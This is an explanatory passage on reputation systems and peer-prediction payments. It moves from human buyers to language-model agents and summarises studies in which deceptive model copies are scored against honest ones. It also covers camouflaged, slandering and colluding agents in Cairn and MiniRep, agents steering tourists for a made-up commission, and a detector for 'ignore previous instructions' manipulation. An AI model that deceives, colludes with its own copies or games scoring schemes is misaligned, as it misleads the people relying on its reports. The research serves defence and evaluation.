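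The proof doesn't cover methods that rely on such advance knowledge, and two of these would work better here. Buyers who base their ratings on the seller's name agree completely about each seller, so they would earn almost nothing under the near-agreement payments, and under Kong and colleagues' method they would pay the fine every time. But the site would again have to know what buyers believed before they bought.

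### Do people find the lying equilibria?

Reporters may find it hard to reach an equilibrium that pays well in theory. Miller and colleagues expected buyers to settle on honesty, because buyers can't easily talk to one another and many would rather tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this on Mechanical Turk, where they recruited more than 3,000 American workers.

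The workers heard a story in which some children visit a house on Halloween and each secretly receives one sweet. There are two kinds of house, which give out the same two kinds of sweets in different proportions. A clown then asks each child which kind of sweet they got and pays them based on what all the children claim. The house stands for the seller, the sweet for the buyer's experience, and the clown for the site.

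Workers played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each worker received $1 plus a bonus equal to the average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In another version, workers played alone and so couldn't coordinate.

An example payment table from Gao and colleagues pays an average of $0.91 for honest reports, $1.50 if everyone always reports one kind of sweet, and $1.20 if everyone always reports the other. When lying together paid more than honesty in their experiment, most players reached an equilibrium where everyone gave the same report, and they stayed with it.

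Gao and colleagues then tried payments of the kind Jurca and Faltings recommend, under which identical claims either weren't an equilibrium or paid less than honesty. Players mostly stopped making identical claims but didn't become honest, whereas most players were honest when there were no peer-prediction payments. A later review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), concludes that the payments made things worse.

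The experiment may exaggerate the danger. The instructions stressed that any claim was acceptable and that the clown couldn't check it, which probably weakened players' usual reluctance to lie. Players also met the same group round after round and could learn from its claims. A buyer, by contrast, may rate a seller only once and never learn whose report the site compared with hers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three other studies in which people reported truthfully under related payment schemes.

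However, buyers could reach a lying equilibrium without trial and error. Jurca and Faltings point out that someone could analyze the payments and tell everybody, through a public blog, which false report pays the most.

### Checking a few reports

All the lying equilibria depend on the site being able to compare buyers' reports only with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore suggest checking some reports against a trusted source. For example, a teaching assistant can mark a few of the essays that students have graded, or a shopping site can hire a tester to buy from a few sellers.

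In their simplest version, the site checks each report with some fixed probability. If it checks, it pays the buyer for agreeing with the tester about this seller, minus a measure of how often they would agree about different sellers. Otherwise, it pays a flat amount. An honest buyer in our example earns 0.125 from a check on average, assuming the tester is as likely as anyone else to get a good lamp. A buyer who bases the report on the seller's name earns nothing from a check on average, because the tester reports on the lamp.

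Suppose testing a lamp is 10 cents' worth of trouble, and the site multiplies the scores by 8. Honest effort then earns a buyer an extra $1 when the site checks her report, so the effort is worthwhile if the site checks at least 10 percent of reports. This is true whatever the other buyers do, because their reports don't affect her payment.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for every peer prediction method they know of that works without advance knowledge, the site needs more checks if it uses the method for the reports it doesn't check. Peer prediction gives each buyer a reason to do what the others do, so if the others are lying, the checks have to overcome that reason too. With the same multiplier, buyers who go by names earn $4 for each unchecked report, while honest buyers earn $1 minus the 10 cents of trouble, whether or not the report is checked. The site would have to check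 about 78 percent of reports to make honesty more profitable.

A site can also make its checks cover more reporters by arranging the reporters in layers, as de Alfaro and colleagues proposed for student grading. Staff check the top layer, and the site scores every other layer against the one above it. The checks keep the top layer honest, the top layer keeps the second honest, and so on down. This argument works only if students know which layer they are in.

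Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown used a system of checks with flat payments in a large university class for three years and report that it worked well. In a course, an assistant can read exactly the same essay as the student, but a tester who orders a lamp receives a different lamp from the one the buyer rated. If the seller recognises the tester, the check may show only how the seller treats testers.

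### Outbidding a bribe

Buyers who coordinate their ratings profit from the site's own payments. If someone else bribes them, the site has to pay them more to keep them honest.

Suppose the seller offers a dissatisfied buyer $5 for praise. Under the original payments a lie costs the buyer 0.128, so the site has to multiply those payments by about 39. An honest report then earns an average of about $21. The smallest of the four payments is now $4.67, and the site can subtract that amount from all of them without affecting anyone's choice, which cuts the average to about $16.40.

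Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce the risk, because the gaps between the payments stay the same. A satisfied buyer who tells the truth now receives about $25.70 if the other buyer was also satisfied, and nothing otherwise. The cheaper payments from the previous section, which reward only a match, lower the average to about $12.30, but an honest buyer still receives either a large sum or nothing, depending on how the other buyer's lamp turned out.

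The seller also has a large advantage because it bribes only the buyers it needs, while the site must pay everyone, since it doesn't know who has received an offer. If the seller bribes one buyer in 50, it spends $5 and the site spends about $615, even with the cheaper payments. To counter a full refund on a $25 product, like those Amazon sellers offered in the Facebook groups, the site would have to pay an average of about $62 per review.

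Bribing several buyers weakens the deterrent further, because it corrupts the reference reports too. If 10 percent of the other buyers have been bribed to leave praise, a dissatisfied buyer's report is more likely to be compared with false praise, and her expected cost of lying drops from $5 to about $2.70. To restore the original deterrent, the site would have to nearly double its payments again.

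Checks against a trusted source avoid that last problem, since a bribed buyer can't corrupt the tester's report, but deterring bribes still requires large stakes. If the site checks 10 percent of reports, it has to multiply the scores for checked reports by about 180 to outweigh a $5 bribe. An honest buyer who happened to get the one good lamp from a bad seller could then lose a great deal of money, so few people would leave ratings.

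It may be easier to make bribes unattractive to the seller. A seller who pays for praise wants to confirm that the buyer posted it, which is why the Amazon sellers paid only after the five stars appeared. If the site shows sellers only averages over many buyers, as eBay did with its detailed scores, a buyer can take the money and report honestly, because the seller can't check what that buyer reported. The drawback is that other buyers can no longer read individual reviews, which often contain the most useful details.

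### When buyer and seller both report

Larger payments can't make peer prediction work against a seller who chooses whom to cheat. But such a seller usually knows what it delivered, so the site could ask both the buyer and the seller what was delivered.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Perceptions and Truth*, study reputations built from users' reports about themselves and each other. Users in their model may want accurate information about others, a flattering score for themselves, or both. Those who want a flattering score have a reason to exaggerate. Naghizadeh and Liu show that, even where the ideal outcome is out of reach, a simple system of rewards and punishments can get such users to take part and supply information that improves the scores.

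*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) uses reports from both the seller and the buyer. After a sale, the site first asks the seller whether something went wrong. If the seller admits it and refunds the price, the matter ends. If the seller claims that all went well, the site asks the buyer. If the buyer complains, one of the two must be lying, but the site can't tell which, so it penalises both. The complaint damages the seller's record, and the buyer pays a small fine.

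The example is a pizza service. A pizza delivered on time costs the customer 1 and is worth 2 to her, while a late one is worth nothing. A nearby restaurant sells a reliably hot pizza for 1.2. Sending a courier at once costs the service 0.8 and delivers the pizza on time in 99 percent of cases. The fine for a complaint is 0.01.

If the customer orders only once, the scheme fails. She won't complain, because she would have to pay the fine and would gain nothing. The service knows this, so it doesn't pay for the courier. The customer expects that, so she goes to the restaurant instead of ordering.

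A regular customer has more leverage because she can take her business elsewhere. Suppose she stops ordering the first time a pizza arrives late without a refund. If the service values her future orders enough, it then does best to hurry every time and refund the few pizzas that are still late. In the example, this requires her to order at least once every six weeks. All reports are then true, and nobody pays a fine.

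Other equilibria are less pleasant. The service may deliver late on purpose now and then to save money, and threaten to refuse future orders from anyone who complains. The customer may put up with this and report that all was well. Jurca and Faltings show that her alternatives limit how often this can happen. A pizza on time leaves her 1 better off, a late one leaves her 1 worse off, and the restaurant leaves her 0.8 better off. If a share γ of her pizzas arrive late without a refund, she keeps ordering only while

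1 − 2γ ≥ 0.8,

so γ can be at most 0.1. At least 90 percent of reports are therefore true in any equilibrium. If the restaurant lowered its price to 1.1, the limit on false reports would drop to 5 percent.

Customers can reduce the limit on false reports further by becoming known for honesty. Suppose the service thinks that some customers complain about every late pizza, whatever the fine. An ordinary customer can imitate them. Each complaint costs her 0.01 but costs the service 2.5, so after a few complaints the service stops delivering late to her. It will deliver late to her at most three times if it believes that 20 percent of customers always report honestly, and at most once if it believes that 40 percent do. In the second case, the limit falls well below 1 percent.

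A fine of 0.01 won't stop a rival who wants to ruin the service with false complaints. But the service knows which pizzas arrived on time, so it can identify the rival from the first false complaint. After that, it can refund every order from that account without delivering a decent pizza. The site doesn't collect reports on refunded orders, so each attacker can make only one false complaint.

If ordinary customers sometimes complain by mistake, the service can't drop everyone who makes one false complaint, so a rival can hide among them. With the numbers above, the service can tolerate false complaints on up to about 7.6 percent of a customer's orders before serving her becomes unprofitable. A rival who stays below that rate may escape notice.

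The scheme also depends on customers keeping the same identity. A rival who can open 50 accounts can file a first complaint from each, for a fine of 0.01 per complaint, and the service has no history with any of those accounts.

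## Do payments for honesty work on language models?

Offering a buyer $4 for an honest rating works, if it works at all, because the buyer wants the money. A language model has no use for money, so the score that would set its payment has to affect something else. A developer can use the score as a training reward, which makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well. A site can use it to choose which models to use in future, or it can pay the agent's owner and leave the owner to make the agent honest.

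Training changes the model. Selection changes only which models write reports, so it can improve the reports even if no model reacts to the score. A payment to a model's owner affects the reports only through what the owner does next.

A site could also describe a payment in the agent's instructions without paying it. Models do react to imaginary money, since the commission that led Pham's consultants to misdirect tourists existed only in their instructions. But that commission was for lying, and it doesn't show that a model would work out which report a peer-prediction formula rewards and then give it.

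### Scoring a written report

The payments described so far suit short reports such as "satisfied", because the site needs the probability of each report given another. Language-model agents mostly write in sentences. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. Given one review of a paper, the model calculates, word by word, the probability of a second reviewer's text. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability, as under the logarithmic rule of Miller and colleagues.

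Suppose the second review includes the sentence "The proof has a gap." The forecasting model might give that sentence a probability of 1 percent if the first reviewer gave vague praise, and 4 percent if the first reviewer wrote that the theory looks shaky. The first reviewer would then score log 4, or about 1.39, higher for criticising the theory than for the vague praise. The site no longer needs to know what reviewers believed beforehand, but it has to trust the model's forecasts.

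A reviewer could still score well by repeating the abstract, since most reviews mention what the paper is about. Lu and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each review as a list of judgments in a standard style. In a second version, they also gave the forecasting model the abstract in advance, so a review that only restated it would add little to the forecast.

They tried this on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, when few reviewers used language models. In 500 comparisons, they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and scored it against another human review. With the abstract given in advance, the average score fell by 5.4 points for GPT-4 and 9.2 for GPT-3.5, but the individual differences had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Assuming these differences were normally distributed, which was roughly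 true, the human review scored higher than GPT-4's only about 64 percent of the time, and 56 percent without the abstract.

Lu and colleagues also scored Yelp reviews of restaurants, which are reports on how a business behaves, but people wrote those reviews and nobody was paid. The machine-written reviews of papers only stood in for low-effort human reviews. The experiments showed that better text scores higher on average, but they did not test whether anyone would write differently to earn a higher score.

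The method also needs the forecasting model's word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. One of the scores in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) doesn't need them, because it uses only a model's answer to whether two texts come from the same source or different ones.

### Choosing models by their scores

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used a similar score to compare language models as reviewers. The score measures how much a model's review raises the log-probability of a human review of the same paper. The usual alternative is to have a strong model such as GPT-4o grade each review.

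Xu and colleagues compared the two methods by altering human reviews of 300 ICLR papers from 2023. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations. The peer score here is the version in which the forecasting model already has the abstract.

| Change to the review | Mark from GPT-4o | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Replaced with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.57 |
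| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o preferred reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract to reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. The peer score was harder to fool but no better at recognising quality in general. On about 180 student reviews of class projects, GPT-4o's marks correlated at 0.54 with the instructor's grades, and the peer score at 0.48.

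When Xu and colleagues ranked the models, several large ones scored above the average human reviewer. Human reviewers scored highest once the forecasting model also had a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had gained by repeating those statements. A site that scored reports on sellers this way would have to watch for the same problem, since a reporter could score well by repeating the seller's own description.

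The score had no consequences for these models, and they reviewed papers, not other agents. So the ranking could help a site choose a reviewer, but it doesn't show whether a model would change its reports to be chosen.

A site also needs to know whether the score can identify a model that is trying to deceive. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested this with exam questions. Several models answer the same question, and a separate forecasting model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. A model earns a high score if its answer helps predict the others' answers. In one test, Qiu and colleagues ran the same model twice, once told to be honest and once told to deceive.

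The results depended heavily on which model made the forecasts. When a model with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made them, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored the deceptive copy on 80 percent of questions. When Mistral 7B made the forecasts for two copies of itself, the honest copy scored higher on 53 percent. In the worst pairing, the honest copy scored higher on 44 percent, so a site that hired the higher scorer would have picked the deceptive copy more often than not.

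Small forecasting models often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong model can work out most answers alone, so it gains little from reading other answers. A weak model depends more on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more harm. Models that graded the answers directly did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

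But a small forecasting model isn't a safe choice for every subject. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge −0.56. Reports on whether an agent kept a promise or treated a customer fairly may well be closer to the humanities than to mathematics. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing forecasting models on a few questions with known answers before relying on one.

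### Training on the score

Qiu and colleagues also used the score as a training reward. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them with a forecasting model of only 135 million parameters. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training the less accurate Llama on 120,000 of these pairs made it more likely to give answers like the higher-scoring one in each pair.

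The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the training never used the correct answers. Training on marks from a model 50 times the size of the forecasting model worked less well. So peer prediction does change a model's answers when a developer trains on the score. This works whether or not the model wants the reward or understands the formula, because training changes the model directly. The same training had little effect on ordinary versions of Llama, which were presumably already answering honestly.

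Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their score if all the models start with the same beliefs. If their initial beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium provided enough models answer and enough make forecasts, but the number needed can be very large. For a question with four possible answers, where the two measures of how much beliefs vary add up to 2, the formula requires about 1,500 models of each kind for 95 percent confidence that no model could gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment had four models answering and one making forecasts, so the evidence that it succeeded comes from the test results rather than this guarantee.

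In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to having agents rate one another. One model answered questions, and three others, with about 7 billion parameters each, judged whether each answer was correct. These three earned scores based only on one another's judgments.

To calculate the score, a program splits eight answers into two batches of four. For each batch, it counts how often two raters both said "correct" (a), how often both said "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagreed in each direction (b and c). It calculates ad − bc for each batch and multiplies the two results. If both raters approve the same two answers in each batch and reject the other two, each batch gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 and the score is 16. A rater who approves everything makes ad − bc zero and earns nothing. A rater who reverses every judgment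 gets −4 in each batch, and the product is again 16, so a consistent liar scores the same as an honest rater.

After each of ten rounds, Chen and colleagues used a program to adjust how likely each rater was to say "correct" or "incorrect", in the direction that raised the rater's score. They did not retrain the models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the majority verdict then led to the right answer 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for the best of the other methods they tried. On the much harder GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.1 to 22.5 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing among its four options.

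The raters started with accuracies of 42, 46 and 63 percent on MMLU and all finished at 68 or 69 percent. They can't just have copied the best rater, because all three finished above its starting accuracy. But rewarding agreement would also make raters more alike if they agreed on wrong answers.

### Paying the owner

None of these studies tested payments to an agent's owner, who would have a reason to respond to them. If switching models or changing the instructions earned an extra 2 cents per report, an owner whose agents filed 100,000 reports a day would gain $2,000 a day.

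The owner might spend that money on making the agents look more carefully. But if agents are paid the most when they all say "satisfied", the owner can make every copy say it by adding one line to their instructions, whereas the workers in the Halloween experiment needed several rounds to settle on the same claim. The owner also collects every copy's payment, like one person with many Sybils.

None of these studies rewarded language-model agents, whether through training, selection or their owners, for reports on one another in a running reputation system. Qiu and colleagues' models only answered questions. Chen and colleagues' raters judged another model's answers but not its conduct, and nobody used their verdicts to decide whom to trust. Chen and colleagues mention reputation systems as future work.

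### Agreement without looking

Peer prediction assumes that two reporters agree because they observed the same thing. Chen and colleagues assume that once we know whether an answer is correct, one rater's mistake tells us nothing about another's. They justify this by saying that the raters run and process their inputs separately. But two models that never exchange a message can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar text.

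Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard of test results, and of 349 models on a similar leaderboard at Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time on Helm and 13 percent on Hugging Face.

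Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer also attracts people who think independently. But the overlap can be very high. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a task closer to reporting on another agent. They compared the models' ratings with their own and found that the models' errors correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies.

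Shared errors could undermine the payments. Suppose raters judge whether agents did their jobs well, and half of the agents did. A careful rater reads the whole record and is right 80 percent of the time. A lazy rater goes by how confident the agent's summary sounds and is right 60 percent of the time. The site pays raters based on how often they agree about the same agent minus how often they agree about different agents, as Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed.

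If careful raters make independent mistakes, two of them agree 68 percent of the time and earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 each. Two lazy copies of one model get the same impression from the same summary, so they always agree and earn 0.5 each. A careful rater scored against a lazy one agrees with it 56 percent of the time and earns only 0.06. Buyers who base their ratings on sellers' names have to settle on that rule somehow, but copies of one model share the same habits from the start. Training on this score would strengthen their habit of rating from the summary.

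Careful rating is still an equilibrium, because a lazy rater scored against a careful one earns 0.06 instead of 0.18. But a developer can't count on training to reach that equilibrium if the models start out rating lazily.

### Does mixing model families help?

A site could score each report against one from a different model family. Suppose two lazy raters from different families form the same impression for the same reason in a fraction s of cases, and otherwise make independent mistakes. Each then earns 0.02 + 0.48s. Careful rating pays more only if s is below about 8 percent.

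Real models probably overlap more than that. The 60 percent agreement on Helm would result if two models erred for the same reason 40 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. This is a rough comparison, since exam mistakes aren't the same as lazy impressions, but the gap is large.

In Kim and colleagues' data, mixing model families also seems to remove little of the overlap. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement on errors, and sharing a basic design added about 8. Two models that shared neither still agreed on errors about 40 percent of the time, roughly three times the rate expected by chance. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points.

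Accuracy mattered more on HELM. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both missed if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. The mistakes of more accurate models are more alike, so mixing model families may become less useful as models improve.

Qiu and colleagues tested honest and deceptive versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, three of each, so the honest answers were neither in the majority nor all from one model family. Smaller forecasting models again tended to separate honest from deceptive answers better, so the score didn't just measure similarity to the majority.

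The score was less reliable when the answers came from copies of one model. When four copies of Llama answered and Mistral 7B made the forecasts, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group. With a much smaller forecasting model, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive copies didn't have to coordinate to score higher, because copies of the same model with similar instructions are likely to tell similar lies.

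A rater can also make the same mistakes as the agent it rates. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' exam answers against their own. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overrating was especially noticeable for some models from the grader's own company. An incompetent agent could therefore get good reports from related models without any of them lying, and scoring those reports against one another would reward the related models.

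Human reports make better references because people are less likely to share a model's habits. Lu et al. and Xu et al. both scored machine-written reviews against human ones. Xu et al. warn that if every reviewer submitted a review written by GPT-4o, the score might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. In a market where agents deal mostly with one another, few people see what happened, so a site would have to pay someone to look.

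The site could also give the forecasting model whatever raters can see at a glance, as Lu and colleagues did with the abstract. If the model already has the agent's confident summary and can predict the impression it makes, a lazy rater's report adds nothing to the forecast and earns nothing extra. But this only works for habits that the site has thought of and the model can predict.

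## How should a system weigh reports it cannot trust?

A site that can't make every reporter honest still has to turn their reports into a score. It can discount a report, giving it less weight because the reporter may be dishonest or mistaken. Discounting costs less than paying for honesty, but it works only if the site can tell, at least roughly, which reports deserve less weight.

### The Beta model

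Many reputation systems use the Beta model, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. It assumes that each subject behaves well with some unknown probability, and it estimates that probability from the good and bad reports. The count starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The imagined reports represent complete ignorance, in which every probability is equally likely, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. One good report raises the score to 0.67, whereas the plain proportion of good reports would be 1. A seller with 98 good reports out of 100 scores 0.97, so it ranks above a seller whose only report is good.

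Suppose a seller has 4 good reports and 16 bad ones, for a score of 5/22, or 0.23. A rating ring adds 30 false good reports, which raise the score to 35/52, or 0.67. If the site gives each false report a weight of 0.1, the 30 count as three, and the score falls to 8/25, or 0.32.

This works because the false reports weigh less than the honest ones. If the site gave all 50 reports a weight of 0.1, the score would still be 0.63. The ring can also make up for a lower weight by posting more reports. To lift the seller to 0.5, it needs 12 false reports at full weight, or 120 at a weight of 0.1. On the Base blockchain, where a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, those 120 would cost about 32 cents.

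### Where do the weights come from?

A system can weigh a report by the reporter's record, but a record of good service doesn't show that the reporter rates others honestly. A seller who ships every parcel on time may still smear a rival. *IPEK* (2026) is a design that addresses this problem in networks of vehicles that report road events to one another. A vehicle that reports most events correctly earns high trust, and an attacker can use that trust to praise accomplices and discredit honest vehicles. A single low rating doesn't show that the rater is dishonest, because an honest witness who has just caught a false report would give the same rating. *IPEK* therefore measures each reporter's credibility separately from its trust, by comparing its ratings of several vehicles with the median rating of each. It uses only vehicles that at least three reporters have rated.

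The median resists a minority of liars. If five reporters rate an honest vehicle 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the mean is 0.54 but the median is 0.8. If a third liar replaces one of the honest reporters, the ratings might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the median drops to 0.1. The two honest reporters then look like liars and lose credibility. A careful liar can also agree with everyone else about 19 vehicles and lie only about the twentieth.

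A reader can instead favour reporters whose past reports matched the reader's own experience, much as the agents in Zhu and colleagues' donation game cross-checked gossip. Colluders can't change that experience, however many there are. But a new reader has no such experience, and a liar can earn trust by telling the truth about the sellers a reader is likely to know. If a seller treats customers differently, an honest report from a customer it cheated will also look false to a customer it served well.

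A site can also make lying harder by giving more weight to reports with evidence, such as a receipt or a log of the transaction. But the reviewers Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook had real receipts, which proved only that they had bought the product.

Finally, a system can give recent reports more weight than old ones, since a seller may have changed. This helps expose a good seller who turns bad, but it lets a cheat wait until the complaints fade. It also gives a ring that posts every week an advantage over satisfied customers who rate once and never return.

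### Honest until a lie pays

A reporter can defeat most of these methods by telling the truth until a lie is profitable enough. If a site scores its reporters with the Beta model, a reporter scores 0.97 after 30 accurate reports, and it then takes 31 false ones to bring that score below 0.5.

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, caps the harm a reporter can do at the amount of good it has already done, plus a small allowance. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* explains how it works in systems that use people's ratings to predict what a user will like.

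Suppose the system is making predictions for a user called Ines. Each time someone rates an item, the system records how much that rating changes its prediction for her. If Ines later rates the item, the rater gains credit if the change made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made the prediction less accurate. Before the system accepts the rater's next rating, it limits the rating's effect so that the harm it could do is no greater than the rater's credit plus an allowance of c/n, where n is the number of false identities the system must withstand and c is the total harm it will tolerate from them.

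No rater can therefore do more than c/n of net harm, and an attacker with n identities can do at most c. This is true even if most raters lie, because the system compares ratings with Ines's opinion rather than the majority's. Honest rating is also the best way to gain influence.

This limit makes the system ignore part of the information from new honest raters. Suppose the system tolerates a total harm of 1 from 100 identities, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. Before each rating the prediction is 0.5, the rater gives the item 1, and Ines later does too. The first rating can move the prediction only to 0.51, because if Ines gave the item 0, the squared error would rise from 0.25 to about 0.26, using the full allowance. When she instead gives it 1, the squared error falls by about 0.01, which almost doubles the harm the rater may risk next time. After eight such ratings, the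 limit no longer restricts the rater.

If the system must withstand 10,000 false identities, the allowance is 0.0001 and an honest rater needs 15 ratings to escape the limit. Protecting against a hundred times as many identities therefore restricts only seven more of each honest rater's ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c.

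They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose this much in the worst case, up to a constant factor, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser. A system could withstand an attacker with unlimited identities only by discarding everything honest raters said.

The bound applies to total prediction error, regardless of how much each error costs the user. A liar could earn credit by predicting which $5 paperbacks Ines will like, then use that credit to recommend a bad $500 camera. A site could reduce this problem by weighting errors by price. False blame is harder to measure. If a falsely low rating persuades Ines not to try an item, she never rates it, and the system never detects that the low rating was false.

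The bound also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker may be able to post a rating that does little harm now but distorts later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat in recommender systems, which often use well-known formulas, so an attacker can predict how they will respond to a rating.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol with a related guarantee for people who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of dealings. If the loss grew with the square root of that number, for example, it would be 10 after 100 dealings and 100 after 10,000, so the loss per dealing would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including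 groups with incompatible tastes.

### Fading reports in Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that AI agents use to share ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. An agent can look up a tool before using it and rate it from 0 to 1 afterwards. Cairn uses the Beta model with two changes.

The first is time decay. Every three days, the weight of old reports halves, so a score drifts back towards 0.5 unless new reports arrive. The second is shrinkage, which pulls a score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence behind it. If the remaining weight of all reports is n, Cairn calculates

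confidence = n / (n + 3)

final score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

The table applies this to the seller with 4 good reports and 16 bad ones, assuming all 20 arrived today and no more follow.

| Days later | Remaining weight of reports | Beta score | Confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

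After 12 days the seller looks almost like a newcomer. Cairn wouldn't recommend the seller, because it leaves out anything with confidence below 0.3, but an agent that looked the seller up would see a nearly neutral score. Fast decay makes sense for software that can break overnight, but less sense for a merchant who can cheat a few customers, close for two weeks and start again.

Shrinkage limits the effect of a single report, so a newcomer whose first rating is 0 still scores 0.46. But shrinkage does little against a large ring, whose 30 false good reports would raise the score of the seller in the example from 0.26 to 0.66 on the first day. Cairn's raters also set the weight of their own evidence, with 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone, so a liar can get full weight by claiming to have used the tool. The formula does not use the reporter's own record.

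Chard and colleagues simulated several attacks with scripted agents that asked one another for work and then rated the results. They used 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula and averaged 100 runs.

| Simulated agent | Its answers | Its ratings of others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | True | Almost always caught if low-rated agents still got requests |
| Camouflaged agent | Correct at first, then always wrong | True | 95% caught during the run, the rest in longer runs |
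| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone | Little harm to honest agents until slanderers neared half of all agents, then nearly all honest agents looked bad |
| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1 inside the group, 0 outside | Caught while the group was a minority |

The persistent liars and camouflaged agents gave bad answers but rated others truthfully, so only the slanderers and colluders tested Cairn against misreports. Averaging explains the sudden failure near one half. If a share s of an honest agent's raters always give it 0 and the rest give it 1, its average is 1 − s, which drops below 0.5 once the slanderers are in the majority.

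How well the system detected liars also depended on how agents chose whom to ask. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random, 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores, and 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

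That last figure arose because the strict filter cut liars off so early that too few reports arrived to identify them, not because it sent them more requests. But the same filter could shut out an honest newcomer. In the simulation, one false rating of 0 would put a newcomer at 0.47. As the rating fades, the score rises towards 0.5 without reaching it, so the newcomer gets no requests and no chance to earn better ratings. To avoid this, agents would have to send some requests to low-rated partners and accept a few bad answers.

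Warnings may also be hard to find. In a test on real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, Chard and colleagues searched for each one by describing a task that an agent had used it for. The right entry appeared in the first five results 34 percent of the time if most of its ratings were bad, and 72 percent of the time otherwise. Complaints tend to describe what went wrong, so they resemble the task description less than success stories do.

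### Checking the current answer in MiniRep

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build a good record before they attack. Ten language-model agents answer the same exam question, and a program combines their answers. The agents don't report on one another, but the program still has to decide how far to trust each of them.

In one question, agents must find the centre of a circle, which is (3, −1). Suppose three dishonest agents with excellent records answer (3, 1) and the other seven answer correctly. If the program gives each dishonest agent a weight of 0.9 and each honest agent a weight of 0.35, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.45.

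MiniRep therefore checks the current answer as well as the record. It estimates an answer's quality from its agreement with the other answers and from the assessment of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. Another program checks for signs of manipulation, such as an instruction to readers to ignore their previous instructions. MiniRep can block up to three suspicious answers out of ten, which cuts their weight by a factor of more than 100,000 before any adjustment for quality.

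It also limits the influence of copies. Three equally trusted agents that run on the same model together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. To apply this limit, the program needs data on which model each agent uses.

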